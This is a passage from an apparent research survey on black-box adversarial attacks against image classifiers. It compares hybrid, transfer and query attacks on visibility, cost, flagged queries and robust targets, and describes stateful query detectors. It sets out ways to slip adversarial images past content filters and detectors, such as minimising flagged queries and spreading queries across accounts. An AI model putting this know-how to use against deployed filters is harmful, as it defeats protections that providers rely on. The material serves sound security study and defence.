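
The LPIPS scores range from 0.042 to 0.320, nearly an eightfold difference between attacks that succeed equally often. A success rate therefore gives little idea of how visible an attack is. Much of the advantage of OPS with ST probably comes from its strong base attack, which can reach 63% with a small perturbation.

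ST minimises

−L(x + d) + λ · ‖d‖∞,

while keeping d within the usual budget. The first term makes the surrogate more likely to err, and the second penalises the largest change to any colour value. Most attacks push many values right up to the limit, which causes coloured speckles and rings around edges. With ST, the largest change still reaches the limit, but Dai and colleagues suggest that fewer values do.

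Adding ST to MI-FGSM at 16/255 lowered LPIPS from 0.289 to 0.198 and raised the success rate slightly, from 42.9% to 44.2%. Both versions used the full L-infinity budget, so the norm did not reflect the improvement. Reducing MI-FGSM's budget instead gave a worse combination of success and visibility. Across seven base attacks, ST lowered LPIPS by an average of 17% and NIQE by 14%.

These gains may be slightly overstated because Dai and colleagues chose λ for each attack using the same 1,000 images they used to report the results. Their average success rates also include the surrogate. If PGD fooled its surrogate almost every time, as is usual, its average of 32% corresponds to about 22% on the seven other models. No people rated the images, so the study shows only that some attacks score better on automatic measures.

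Two more studies cast doubt on a fixed trade-off between visibility and transfer. *SCOOTER* (2025) used human ratings and found no consistent link between how hard an adversarial image was to notice and how many models it fooled. *Adversarial Example Soups* (2024) averaged several adversarial versions of the same image, which improved transfer and four measures of image quality. Averaging probably cancels the parts of the perturbation that vary from one version to the next.

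The attacks in the Pareto study send no queries to the target, so its figures do not apply directly to hybrids, but the comparison problem does. A hybrid attacker can use queries to improve an image that fails to transfer, so it may need a smaller perturbation budget than a pure transfer attacker. Most papers on score-based hybrids do not measure this possible benefit, because they fix the perturbation budget and report only success rates and queries. A better test would fix the success rate and the query limit, then compare visibility.

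### GreedyPixel: small changes, many queries

Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GreedyPixel*, did measure the visibility of several hybrids. Their own attack changes one pixel at a time:

1. Compute the surrogate's gradient and add up its absolute values over the three colours of each pixel. Rank the pixels by this total.
2. Take the highest-ranked pixel and try every combination of raising or lowering its three colour values by the full budget. This gives eight candidates.
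3. Query the target with all eight. Keep the best one if it lowers the target's margin, and otherwise leave the pixel as it was.
4. Continue with the next pixel until the label changes or the queries run out.

The attack uses the surrogate only to choose the order in which it tries pixels, and uses the target's scores to choose which changes to keep. At eight queries per pixel, a limit of 20,000 queries lets it try 2,500 pixels, or about 5% of a 224×224 image, and the rest stay unchanged.

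The table shows the results for an undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255.

| Attack | Success | Average queries | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPS (transfer) | 16.1% | 0 | 0.0233 |
| SQBA | 21.6% | 15,538 | 0.0224 |
| GFCS | 42.2% | 12,217 | 0.0229 |
| GreedyPixel | 60.0% | 13,152 | 0.0002 |

GreedyPixel's LPIPS was about a hundredth that of the other attacks, and it succeeded more often, but it used far more queries than modern hybrids typically do. The average query counts make GFCS look slower than it was because they include failed attacks. If each failure used all 20,000 queries, successful attacks took an average of about 1,600 queries with GFCS and about 8,600 with GreedyPixel.

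The choice of surrogate may have favoured GreedyPixel too. All the attacks used the same surrogate, apparently a robust model, because Wang and colleagues found that robust surrogates gave GreedyPixel better image quality. Such models rank edges and textured areas highly, where people are less likely to notice a change. But the target had ordinary training, and Suya and colleagues had found that images crafted on robust surrogates transfer poorly to ordinary models. This and the tight L-infinity budget probably help to explain why GFCS did so much worse here than in Lord and colleagues' tests.

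When Wang and colleagues removed the limit on how much each pixel could change, GreedyPixel succeeded on 99.9% of images with an average of 980 queries, but its LPIPS rose to 0.0232. The attack can therefore use fewer queries by making larger changes, or use more queries to keep the image looking cleaner.

Whether the cleaner image is worth the extra queries depends on whether people can see the difference. If they cannot notice a perturbation with an LPIPS of 0.02, lowering it to 0.0002 gains the attacker nothing. Wang and colleagues did not test this with human viewers.

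### Compression, automatic detection and a survey

An image can look normal to people and still have statistical traces that software can detect. Panebianco and colleagues tested both the images' appearance and whether software could detect such traces. They also tested whether the attack survived JPEG compression, which many websites apply to uploaded images.

The paper that introduced ECLIPSE, a score-based hybrid, compared it with SimBA, the Square Attack and SimBA-DCT, a version of SimBA that adds wave patterns instead of changing individual pixels. The attacks had to make a ResNet152V2 classify photographs of cats as dogs. ECLIPSE used a DenseNet201 as its surrogate.

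ECLIPSE uses its surrogate to make a heatmap of the regions that matter most for classification. It then probes individual colour values, increasingly restricting the search to those regions, and measures how each change affects the target's score for "dog". It blurs the resulting gradient estimate, which spreads each measurement to neighbouring pixels, and then uses the estimate to change the image. It keeps the new image if the score rises.

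For the detection test, Panebianco and colleagues calculated each image's frequency spectrum, which separates broad shading from fine detail. They trained a separate classifier for each attack to tell its images from unaltered ones, with 150 adversarial images per attack. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen adversarial image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

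For the visibility test, 127 people rated images on a four-point scale from "not altered" to "very much visible". The table gives the share of ratings in the two lowest categories, "not altered" and "slightly visible". The compression column gives the share of images whose score for "dog" fell by less than 0.3.

| Attack | Small score loss after JPEG | Detection AUC | Low visibility ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
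| ECLIPSE | 89.3% | 0.50 | 62.6% |
| SimBA | 4.0% | 0.63 | 27.2% |
| SimBA-DCT | 4.7% | 0.73 | 82.3% |
| Square Attack | 26.7% | 0.96 | 8.9% |

SimBA-DCT was the hardest attack for people to notice but the second easiest for software to detect. SimBA was harder than SimBA-DCT to detect automatically, but more than half of its ratings were "very much visible". All the attacks in the survey had the same L-infinity budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), but their share of low ratings ranged from 9% to 82%, which is direct evidence that an L-infinity budget does not control how visible an attack is to people.

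The Square Attack was detected with an AUC of 0.96 because it leaves high-frequency traces, which Panebianco and colleagues attribute to its starting pattern. ECLIPSE was harder to detect but took a median of 8,125 queries. The Square Attack took fewer, although it failed on 13 of the 150 images.

Accuracy would have been a misleading measure of detection because most of the test images were unaltered, so a detector could score well by labelling nearly every image normal. The detector for ECLIPSE was right 87% of the time but caught only about 1% of the adversarial images.

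The compression result is weaker than it looks. ECLIPSE stops once the target's score for "dog" exceeds 0.5, so even a drop of less than 0.3 in that score could restore the correct label. Under a stricter measure that required a drop below 0.05, 18.7% of ECLIPSE's images and 15.3% of the Square Attack's survived. If each group contained 150 images, the difference is five images, which could easily be due to chance.

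To find out what the surrogate contributed, Panebianco and colleagues removed it and ran ECLIPSE again. They also tested the attack without blurring.

| Version | Detection AUC | Median queries | Small score loss after JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete attack | 0.50 | 8,125 | 89.3% |
| Without surrogate | 0.71 | 9,880 | 90.0% |
| Without blurring | 0.68 | 12,870 | 24.0% |

The surrogate made the images harder to detect and saved 18% of the queries, but it had almost no effect on compression. It also had little effect on visibility, since more than 60% of participants saw no difference between images made with and without it. Blurring helped with compression, detection and queries but made the changes to the images more visible to over half of the participants.

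The ablation is the best evidence here that a surrogate can reduce detectability, but it covered only one label change, from cat to dog, on one target with one surrogate. The detection test also used a loose budget of 0.1, about 26/255, and only one type of detector. With an AUC of 0.50 on ECLIPSE, this detector found no usable pattern, but a different one might. The survey is also limited because most participants were probably under 30. Participants who had never heard of adversarial examples gave higher visibility ratings even to unaltered photographs, so such surveys need unaltered images for comparison.

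### The cost of flagged queries

Total query counts treat every query as equally expensive. This makes sense if the attacker pays a fixed fee, but a content filter may warn or suspend a user who keeps submitting images that it blocks. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore define the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total · c_0 + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

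where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the target flags, c_0 is the base cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flag. Only the target's answer determines whether a query counts as flagged. A harmless photograph that the filter blocks by mistake is flagged, while a successful adversarial image is not.

The table shows the median number of queries that decision-based attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50 needed to reach a median L2 distance of 10 or a median L-infinity distance of 8/255. Each seed's original label counts as the bad one. RayS is a ray search designed for L-infinity budgets.

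| Norm | Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| L2 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| L2 | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| L2 | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| L-infinity | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| L-infinity | RayS | 328 | 244 (74%) |

Under the L-infinity norm, the target flagged a larger share of RayS's queries than of HopSkipJump's, but the cost depends on the number of flags. With a base cost of 1, RayS costs 328 + 244 · c_flagged and HopSkipJump costs 3,591 + 1,789 · c_flagged:

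| Extra cost of a flag | RayS | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 328 | 3,591 |
| 10 | 2,768 | 21,481 |
| 1,000 | 244,328 | 1,792,591 |

RayS is 7 to 11 times cheaper in every case. Here, the attack with fewer total queries also has fewer flagged queries, so the usual measure, total queries, correctly identifies the better attack.

Attackers can change how they search to make fewer flagged queries, but this may take more queries overall. A modified version of OPT reached the same L2 distance with 686 flagged queries, compared with HopSkipJump's 953, but needed roughly 1.7 million queries in total. By the formula, it costs less than HopSkipJump only if a flagged query costs more than about 6,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

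Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from the published rules of two social networks that a flagged query costs between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much as a harmless one. The modified OPT could be cheaper or more expensive than HopSkipJump, depending on the true ratio within this range. The estimate is very rough because the networks do not publish the details of their filters.

The trade added far fewer queries for RayS. On ImageNet, a modified version cut flagged queries by a factor of about 2.4 while making 3.4 times as many harmless ones. Because the original RayS made only 84 harmless queries, the total rose to only about 390. However, an attack that makes few flagged queries can still visibly alter the image. In a test on a commercial image filter, the modified RayS reduced flagged queries from 172 to 79, but the median perturbation was a noticeable 32/255.

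### Attacks for any cost ratio

Minimising only the number of flagged queries assumes that harmless queries are free. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) objects that some of the modified attacks make around a million harmless queries for every 100 flagged ones. Even if a flagged query costs 1,000 times as much as a harmless one, those harmless queries make up about 91% of the total cost.

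Four decision-based attacks have been adapted so that the attacker can set the ratio between the cost of a flagged query and that of a harmless one, and minimise the total cost. When a flagged query cost only twice as much as a harmless one, the adaptations helped little. At the same total cost, HopSkipJump's median L2 distortion on one ImageNet network fell from 2.24 to 2.13.

The benefit was much greater at a ratio of 1,000. With a total cost limit of 250,000, which allows at most 250 flagged queries, the adapted HopSkipJump reduced the median distortion from 23.7 to 12.3 on one network and from 22.5 to 10.7 on another. Salmani and colleagues also compared their four attacks with Debenedetti and colleagues' modified HopSkipJump on a ResNet-50. All four attacks did better than the modified HopSkipJump at ratios of 10,000 and 100,000, and even when only flagged queries counted.

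These results are good evidence that an attack designed for one cost ratio can be wasteful at another. The method assumes that the decision boundary is nearly flat close to the image, which may not hold for every model. Its cost formula leaves out stateful detectors, which compare each query with earlier ones and may react even if the target flags none of the queries.

### Which costs hybrids lower

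There is strong evidence that surrogates reduce the total number of queries, at least for undefended targets and surrogates that match them well. There is much less evidence about the other kinds of stealth. In label-only attacks such as Prior-OPT, surrogates can reduce the L2 distortion reached with a given number of queries, but a smaller norm does not always mean a less visible change. ECLIPSE's surrogate made its images harder to detect in one narrow test and had little effect on what people saw.

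Nobody appears to have measured how many of a hybrid attack's queries are flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues say their cost measure would be useful for the query stage of hybrids, but they did not test any. None of the four attacks that Salmani and colleagues adapted uses a surrogate.

Some of the missing numbers can be worked out. If an untargeted score-based attack starts from the seed and stops as soon as the label changes, and only the original label counts as bad, the target flags every query except the last. GFCS needed a median of four queries on ResNet-50 in Lord and colleagues' tests, so a typical successful attack would make only three flagged queries, even though these would be most of its queries.

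Comparing GFCS with RayS's 244 flagged queries is unfair because GFCS had a different budget and used confidence scores. Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that any security filter would reveal those scores. Their formula would also give a very high cost for a long score-based search, which even GFCS sometimes needs.

A transfer attack makes no flagged queries while crafting its image. If the image fools the target, a warm-start attack succeeds with no flags. Otherwise, the target flags the image, and the search that follows may add many more flags. The average number of flags therefore depends heavily on the transfer rate and on how many queries the attacker is willing to make for difficult images.

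For label-only hybrids, the number of flagged queries is harder to predict. Similar attacks without surrogates have about half of their queries flagged. A surrogate that halved the total number of queries would halve the flagged ones only if that share stayed the same. The share could rise or fall, because a surrogate changes which images the attacker sends.

Retraining a surrogate on the target's answers can add flagged queries, because the training images need to include some that the target flags. Debenedetti and colleagues did not measure how many such images retraining would need. Retraining would reduce the total number of flagged queries only if the better surrogate prevented more of them in later attacks than the retraining added.

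Researchers could fill most of these gaps without designing new attacks. Hybrid attacks already receive a label or scores for every query, so an evaluation could count how often the target returns the label the attacker wants to avoid and report these flagged queries alongside the total.

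## Results against adversarially trained models

Researchers who propose hybrid attacks have mostly tested them on undefended networks. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) evaluates attacks on robust models. It uses the same 5,000 ImageNet images as RobustBench, and untargeted attacks with an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

They compared three kinds of attack:

- Nine transfer attacks, which crafted images on a single ordinary network.
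- Two attacks that only query the target, with a limit of 1,000 queries per image: the Square Attack, which uses scores, and SignFlip, which uses only labels.
- Two hybrids: BASES, which searched over the weights of ten ordinary surrogates, and TREMBA, which searched the code of a generator trained on four.

The hybrids had very different query limits. BASES made 20 rounds of weight updates, which take a few dozen queries at most, while TREMBA could use about 4,000.

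### An ordinary and a robust ResNet-50

The first targets were two ResNet-50 models, one trained normally and one with standard adversarial training. The table shows how much lower the success rates were against the adversarially trained model.

| Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM (transfer) | 57.8% → 1.5% | 77.3% → 3.5% | 88.8% → 10.5% |
| BASES (hybrid) | 81.1% → 2.8% | 96.1% → 5.1% | 99.6% → 13.8% |
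| TREMBA (hybrid) | 89.6% → 3.6% | 99.5% → 9.5% | 99.8% → 32.7% |

At 4/255, the Square Attack succeeded on 16% of images against the robust model, far more than either hybrid. TREMBA rarely succeeded against the robust model at 4/255, but it succeeded on a third of images at 16/255.

Djilani and colleagues report that adversarial training cut the Square Attack's success rate from 79% to 16%, but elsewhere they give 79% as the attack's result at 16/255 with twice as many queries. If the second description is right, the two success rates were measured under different budgets.

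Giving the hybrids more resources at 4/255 barely helped. With four times as many search steps, or about 16,000 queries, TREMBA's success rate on the robust model rose only to 5.2%. BASES stayed below 3% when each of its white-box attacks on the surrogates ran four times as long, although this gave it no extra queries to the target.

The Square Attack did better than TREMBA with a small fraction of the queries. The likely reason is that the Square Attack is not limited to perturbations derived from ordinary networks, as TREMBA and BASES are, and few such perturbations fool a robust target.

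This also limits what the results show about hybrids in general. Other hybrids use surrogates to start or steer a search but can still try any perturbation within the budget, so a poor surrogate should weaken them less. In the 2019 tests of the Hybrid Batch Attack, for example, ordinary surrogates saved almost no queries against a robust model, but the query search still worked.

### How much white-box attacks still find

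Djilani and colleagues then attacked nine robust models from RobustBench. The strongest, Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, are large networks trained with adversarial examples, extensive pretraining and data augmentation. The table gives success rates at a perturbation budget of 4/255. The two hybrids used ordinary surrogates.

| Robust target | AutoAttack | Square Attack | SignFlip | TREMBA | BASES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
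| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 20.6% | 4.6% | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% | 4.3% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 42.9% | 15.1% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0% | 8.6% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

AutoAttack's results show that adversarial images exist within the budget for at least a quarter of the images on Swin-L. The Square Attack succeeded on about a third as many images as AutoAttack, and BASES on about a twentieth as many. The hybrids' low success rates therefore partly reflect weak attacks and do not mean that Swin-L is safe on 99% of images.

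AutoAttack's 26% and Swin-L's robust accuracy of 59.6% on RobustBench add up to about 86%. Most of the remaining 14% comes from images that the model misclassifies even without an attack.

Models that resisted AutoAttack better usually resisted the black-box attacks better too. Among the large models with the strongest training, however, size and architecture made almost no difference. The Square Attack succeeded on 8.6% to 8.9% of images against all four of these models, two convolutional networks and two transformers.

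The main exception was a defence that combines the outputs of a robust model and an ordinary one to keep accuracy high on unaltered images. AutoAttack succeeded on only 25.5% of images against this defence, its lowest rate against any of the nine models. But BASES succeeded on 4.8%, nearly four times its rate against Swin-L. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary model made the defence vulnerable to images crafted on ordinary surrogates.

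### Switching to robust surrogates

To test this idea more directly, Djilani and colleagues repeated the attacks with robust surrogates. For the transfer attacks, they replaced an ordinary wide ResNet with a robust one of the same architecture. For the hybrids, they replaced the ordinary ensembles with this robust network and a robust transformer, Swin-B. Each pair of figures in the table gives the success rate with ordinary surrogates, then with robust ones.

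| Target | BASES | TREMBA | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 81.1% → 17.9% | 89.6% → 67.5% | 51.6% → 16.0% |
| ResNet-18, robust | 2.4% → 12.0% | 4.1% → 10.6% | 1.0% → 12.4% |
| ConvNeXt-L, robust | 1.2% → 12.0% | 1.5% → 4.9% | 0.6% → 9.7% |
| Robust and ordinary combined | 4.8% → 11.8% | 2.9% → 5.3% | 2.0% → 7.6% |
| Swin-L, robust | 1.3% → 12.6% | 1.3% → 4.4% | 0.5% → 8.9% |

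After switching to robust surrogates, BASES succeeded on ten times as many images against Swin-L. It found more adversarial images than the Square Attack, with far fewer queries, and almost half as many as AutoAttack. Against the undefended ResNet-50, the same switch reduced its successes by more than three quarters.

Little of the improvement seems to come from the queries. MI-FGSM sends no queries while crafting an image, yet with a robust surrogate it fooled Swin-L on 8.9% of images, slightly more than the Square Attack did with 1,000 queries. It also did slightly better than BASES on the robust ResNet-18. BASES led by 3.7 points on Swin-L, but it also had a second surrogate, Swin-B, a smaller version of the target. A plain transfer attack with the same two surrogates would show how much the weight search added.

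That search also had only one number to adjust, because there were two surrogates and their weights add up to 1. A larger ensemble of robust models might make BASES considerably stronger, since in its original paper it worked much better with 20 ordinary surrogates than with four. The smaller number of surrogates may also explain part of its fall on the undefended ResNet-50. The type of training clearly matters too, because MI-FGSM used one network of the same architecture in both cases and still lost more than two thirds of its successes there.

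An attack called LGV provided an accidental test of whether the surrogate's robustness is responsible. LGV trains its surrogate for a few more rounds at a high learning rate, saves many versions along the way and crafts images on all of them. When Djilani and colleagues started this process from the robust surrogate, the saved versions had a robust accuracy of 0%. The GHOST attack, which randomly varies the surrogate without retraining it, kept an average robust accuracy of 51.5%.

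Switching from the ordinary surrogate to the robust one raised GHOST's success rate on Swin-L from 0.5% to 8.2%, but raised LGV's only from 1.1% to 1.6%. On the undefended ResNet-50, LGV with the robust surrogate still succeeded on 81% of images, while GHOST succeeded on only 18%. Because both attacks started from the same robust network, this is good evidence that robustness itself makes a surrogate useful against robust targets and much less useful against ordinary ones.

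The result also suggests a risk in hybrids that retrain their surrogates on the target's answers. If retraining removes a surrogate's robustness, it could make the surrogate less effective for attacking a robust target, even while the two models agree more often on ordinary images. Retraining doesn't always have this effect, since it made the surrogates more robust in the 2019 tests on digits.

### Why training matters more than architecture

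To explain these results, Djilani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between surrogate and target gradients on 1,000 ImageNet images. The gradients of robust targets aligned better with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary surrogates, even when the robust surrogates had very different architectures and sizes.

Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern in transfer rates. They used ordinary and robust versions of ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B, each as both surrogate and target. With one standard transfer attack, the best surrogate for the robust ResNet-50 was the robust ConvNeXt-B, not the ordinary ResNet-50. The ordinary ResNet-50 was an exception, because adversarial images from all the models transferred well to it.

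They attribute the pattern to the level of detail each model responds to. An image can be split into spatial frequencies, from broad shading at the low end to fine texture at the high end. Splitting a model's gradient the same way shows which frequencies affect its predictions most. The ordinary models responded fairly evenly across the range but responded little to some frequencies, including very low ones. The robust models responded most to the frequencies that had little effect on the ordinary ones.

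An attack follows the surrogate's gradient, so its perturbation mainly contains frequencies the surrogate responds to. A perturbation crafted on an ordinary network therefore uses much of its limited budget on patterns that barely affect a robust one. This explanation fits the transfer rates, but it rests on a correlation across six models. A stronger test would remove particular frequencies from a perturbation and measure whether it still transfers.

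Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, compared adversarial perturbations on CIFAR-10. Perturbations from different attacks and models were more alike when the models had the same type of training. Among models trained against L-infinity perturbations, the average cosine similarity was 0.23, which is high for images with 3,072 colour values, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Perturbations from ordinary models were less alike.

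### Not knowing how the target was trained

An attacker who can run only one attack has to guess whether the target is robust. Suppose the target is either the undefended ResNet-50 or the robust Swin-L, and p is the probability that it is Swin-L. With BASES, the expected success rate is the same for both kinds of surrogate when

81.1(1 − p) + 1.3p = 17.9(1 − p) + 12.6p.

This gives p ≈ 0.85, so robust surrogates are the better choice only if the attacker is at least 85% sure that the target is robust. They gain 11 points if the guess is right and lose 63 if it is wrong. The corresponding threshold is about 81% for MI-FGSM and 87% for TREMBA.

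An attacker who can query the target has less need to guess its defence. Running BASES with ordinary surrogates and then with robust ones would succeed on at least 81% of images for the undefended model and at least 12.6% for Swin-L, using at most twice the queries. Not knowing the defence would therefore lead to more queries rather than fewer successes, which is an advantage of hybrids over pure transfer attacks with a single attempt.

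In the 2019 experiment, images crafted on an ensemble of ordinary and robust surrogates transferred well only to the ordinary target. BASES might avoid this by shifting weight to the robust surrogates after a few queries to the target, but Djilani and colleagues used only one kind of surrogate at a time. Prior-OPT can also weight its surrogates this way, but its tests on robust models used only robust surrogates.

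### Larger perturbations and more queries

Robust models look much less secure in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, which tested two adversarially trained ResNets using targeted attacks with an L-infinity budget of 0.03 (about 8/255) and up to 100,000 queries. The strongest score-based method was MCG, a hybrid that adapts both a perturbation generator and a surrogate to the target during the attack. Its success rate on these models was only 10% to 15% lower than on an ordinary ResNet-50.

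Several differences could explain the contrast with BASES and TREMBA. MCG's tests allowed perturbations twice as large and involved many more queries, and MCG can correct its generator, which TREMBA cannot do. One of the two robust targets was also fairly weak because it had been trained against changes of only 1/255.

Both studies test SignFlip, which helps separate the effect of the limits from that of the attack. In Djilani and colleagues' tests, with 1,000 queries and a budget of 4/255, it succeeded on about 4% of images for robust ResNets. In Zheng and colleagues' tests its success rate exceeded 70%, even though the attacks were targeted, which is harder. SignFlip uses no surrogate and only the target's output labels, so the looser limits and weaker target in Zheng and colleagues' tests must account for most of the difference. They may also explain much of MCG's success.

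Some attacks failed even with more queries. OPT and Sign-OPT often failed on every image against the robust models, while RayS also exceeded 70%. SignFlip and RayS both search over the signs of the changes, which suits an L-infinity budget, whereas Sign-OPT follows an estimated gradient.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, posted in January 2026, extends the sign-based approach. Its attack, DPAttack, needs no surrogate and no assumption about how the target was trained. It splits the seed into small blocks, measures how much each spatial frequency varies between them, and draws random noise with the same pattern of variation. The signs of this noise give the starting direction. The search then flips neighbouring values with the same sign together, which leaves far fewer choices than flipping them one by one.

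With 1,000 queries, two versions of DPAttack succeeded on the following shares of 200 images for robust wide ResNets:

| Attack | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| RayS | 44.5% | 20.5% |
| ADBA | 45.0% | 20.0% |
| DPAttack, block size chosen for each image | 48.5% | 21.0% |
| DPAttack, best fixed block size | 50.5% | 22.5% |

The lead over older attacks is small. On ImageNet, the best version used the fixed block size that had performed best on average across query limits, and it fooled the model on 11 more images than ADBA. The version that chose the block size during the attack led ADBA by seven images. Both versions succeeded on more than 95% of images against an undefended ResNet-50 with the same number of queries.

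The ImageNet figure is also far above SignFlip's 4%, but the perturbation budgets probably differ. DPAttack's main tests allow 0.05, or about 13/255. If the robust test did too, each colour value could change by about three times as much as in Djilani and colleagues' tests. A fair comparison would test DPAttack and a hybrid such as Prior-OPT on the same robust target with the same budget, and run Prior-OPT with both ordinary and robust surrogates.

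The DPAttack paper argues that surrogate-guided attacks work less well when the surrogate and target have different architectures. The results on robust models suggest that a difference in training can matter more. A robust convolutional surrogate was far more useful against Swin-L, a transformer, than a normally trained one with the same architecture.

### Cleaning the image before classification

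A defender can also use input purification, which tries to remove a perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. Djilani and colleagues tested only defences built into the model and left preprocessing for future work. Zheng and colleagues covered defences based on adversarial training, random noise and altered scores.

Some indirect evidence comes from a query-attack study that Djilani and colleagues cite. Preprocessing made attacks about seven times less effective if the attacker ignored it, but attacks designed to account for it overcame it easily. Images from DASH, the white-box attack that blends several methods, also still fooled robust models after four kinds of clean-up.

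A hybrid attacker could add a cleaning step like the target's to the surrogates, so that only perturbations that survive it look promising. The surrogates would then have to match the target in both cleaning and training. The attacker could detect a wrong guess about the cleaning step from the target's answers, but might need many queries to find the right one.

### Training a model against public surrogates

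Standard adversarial training prepares a model for an attacker who knows its weights. Sitawarin and colleagues consider a weaker attacker, who downloads public models, uses them to craft adversarial images and sends those to the target. This attacker cannot train a surrogate or run a long series of queries. Their defence, PubDef, trains the model on images that such an attacker might send.

The training minimises

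L(f(x), y) + π_1 · L(f(x_1), y) + … + π_n · L(f(x_n), y),

where x_1 to x_n are versions of the same image crafted on different public models, and the weights π add up to 1. In practice, picking one public model at random at each step usually works well. The crafted images do not depend on the model in training, so the defender can make them all in advance. For 50 passes through the data, Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that this takes about half as long as standard adversarial training.

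A defender can use a few public models instead of all of them. PubDef uses one ordinary model, one trained against L-infinity perturbations and one trained to handle corruptions such as blur. For CIFAR-10, it adds one trained against L2 perturbations. Using all 24 public models instead of these four raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack by only about one percentage point.

Sitawarin and colleagues tested PubDef against 264 combinations of 24 public models and 11 transfer attacks. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images, followed by accuracy under the most successful combination.

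| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% / 0.0% | 81.5% / 0.0% | 80.4% / 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% / 68.8% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 63.0% / 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% / 88.6% | 76.2% / 50.8% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

On ImageNet, PubDef lost less than two points of accuracy on clean images and was 27 points more accurate under attack than adversarial training. It also generalized well to attacks not used in training. Its ImageNet accuracy was 70.6% under the few attacks used in training, only 7.6 points higher than under the worst-case attack. On the other datasets, the difference was less than two points. Crafting images on several public models at once did not produce a stronger attack on CIFAR-10.

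The ImageNet comparison may be somewhat unfair to adversarial training. The robust ResNet-50 kept 36.2% accuracy under these transfer attacks, while RobustBench lists about 35% for what appears to be the same model under white-box AutoAttack at 4/255. Transfer attacks are rarely this close in strength to white-box ones. If the budgets were the same, one of the 12 robust public models was probably very similar to this ResNet-50, which would have given the attacker an unusually good surrogate.

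PubDef offers little protection outside its intended setting. A white-box PGD attack reduced its accuracy to 0%. Sitawarin and colleagues also ran the Square Attack on the CIFAR-10 models, with and without an existing defence that adds random noise to each query.

| Training | Noise | No attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | No | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
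| PubDef | No | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 89.2% | 75.4% | 66.2% |
| Adversarial | Yes | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |
| PubDef | Yes | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |

Without noise, 1,000 queries removed nearly all of PubDef's advantage over an undefended model. With noise, PubDef did slightly better than adversarial training, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell by seven points, which removes much of its appeal.

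The PubDef study did not test hybrid attacks, because its threat model excludes query searches. Against PubDef alone, a warm start on public models would probably produce few direct successes, but the query search that follows would meet little resistance. Hybrids such as LeBA and QueryNet could also train surrogates on the target's answers. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that such a private surrogate might bypass the defence, so they recommend PubDef only alongside other measures that stop or limit query attacks.

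## Results against defences that watch queries or alter scores

A provider can also leave the model unchanged and defend its interface. Some defences look for series of queries that resemble an attack, and others return scores that mislead the attacker's search. Both act against the query part of a hybrid attack, but the tests described here mostly use attacks with no surrogate model and therefore no transfer part.

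### The parts of a stateful detector

A query search sends the target many slightly different versions of one image, which ordinary users seldom do. Stateful detectors rely on this difference. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, break such a detector into parts:

1. A feature extractor turns each image into a shorter description that stays much the same when the image changes slightly.
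2. A query store keeps the descriptions of recent queries.
3. A similarity test compares each new description with the stored ones and raises an alarm if one is closer than a set threshold.
4. The response is usually to reject the query or ban the account.

A detected query is not necessarily a flagged query, because the detector reacts to similarity and not to content.

### From accounts to fingerprints

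The original design comes from Chen, Carlini and Wagner's *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). It stores each account's queries separately and extracts their features with a neural network called the similarity encoder. The detector measures how far each new query is from the k most similar earlier ones and raises an alarm if the distance is small. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) applies this design to attacks that make a model perform a different task, and notes that the detector can raise at most one alarm for every k + 1 queries.

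The provider keeps the encoder secret so that nobody can practise against it, but a ban still reveals that the account's recent queries looked alike. Chen, Carlini and Wagner therefore consider delaying each ban until the account's query count reaches a power of two. If no account makes more than 2²⁰ queries, there are only 21 possible moments for a ban, so its timing reveals at most log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits about the encoder. However, the delay might halve the number of accounts an attacker needs.

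*Blacklight* (2020) criticises this design because training the encoder is complicated, so the detector existed only for small images such as those in CIFAR-10. The paper also objects that the detector clears its store after each alarm, so it catches only a small share of an attack's queries, and a persistent attacker can continue from other accounts.

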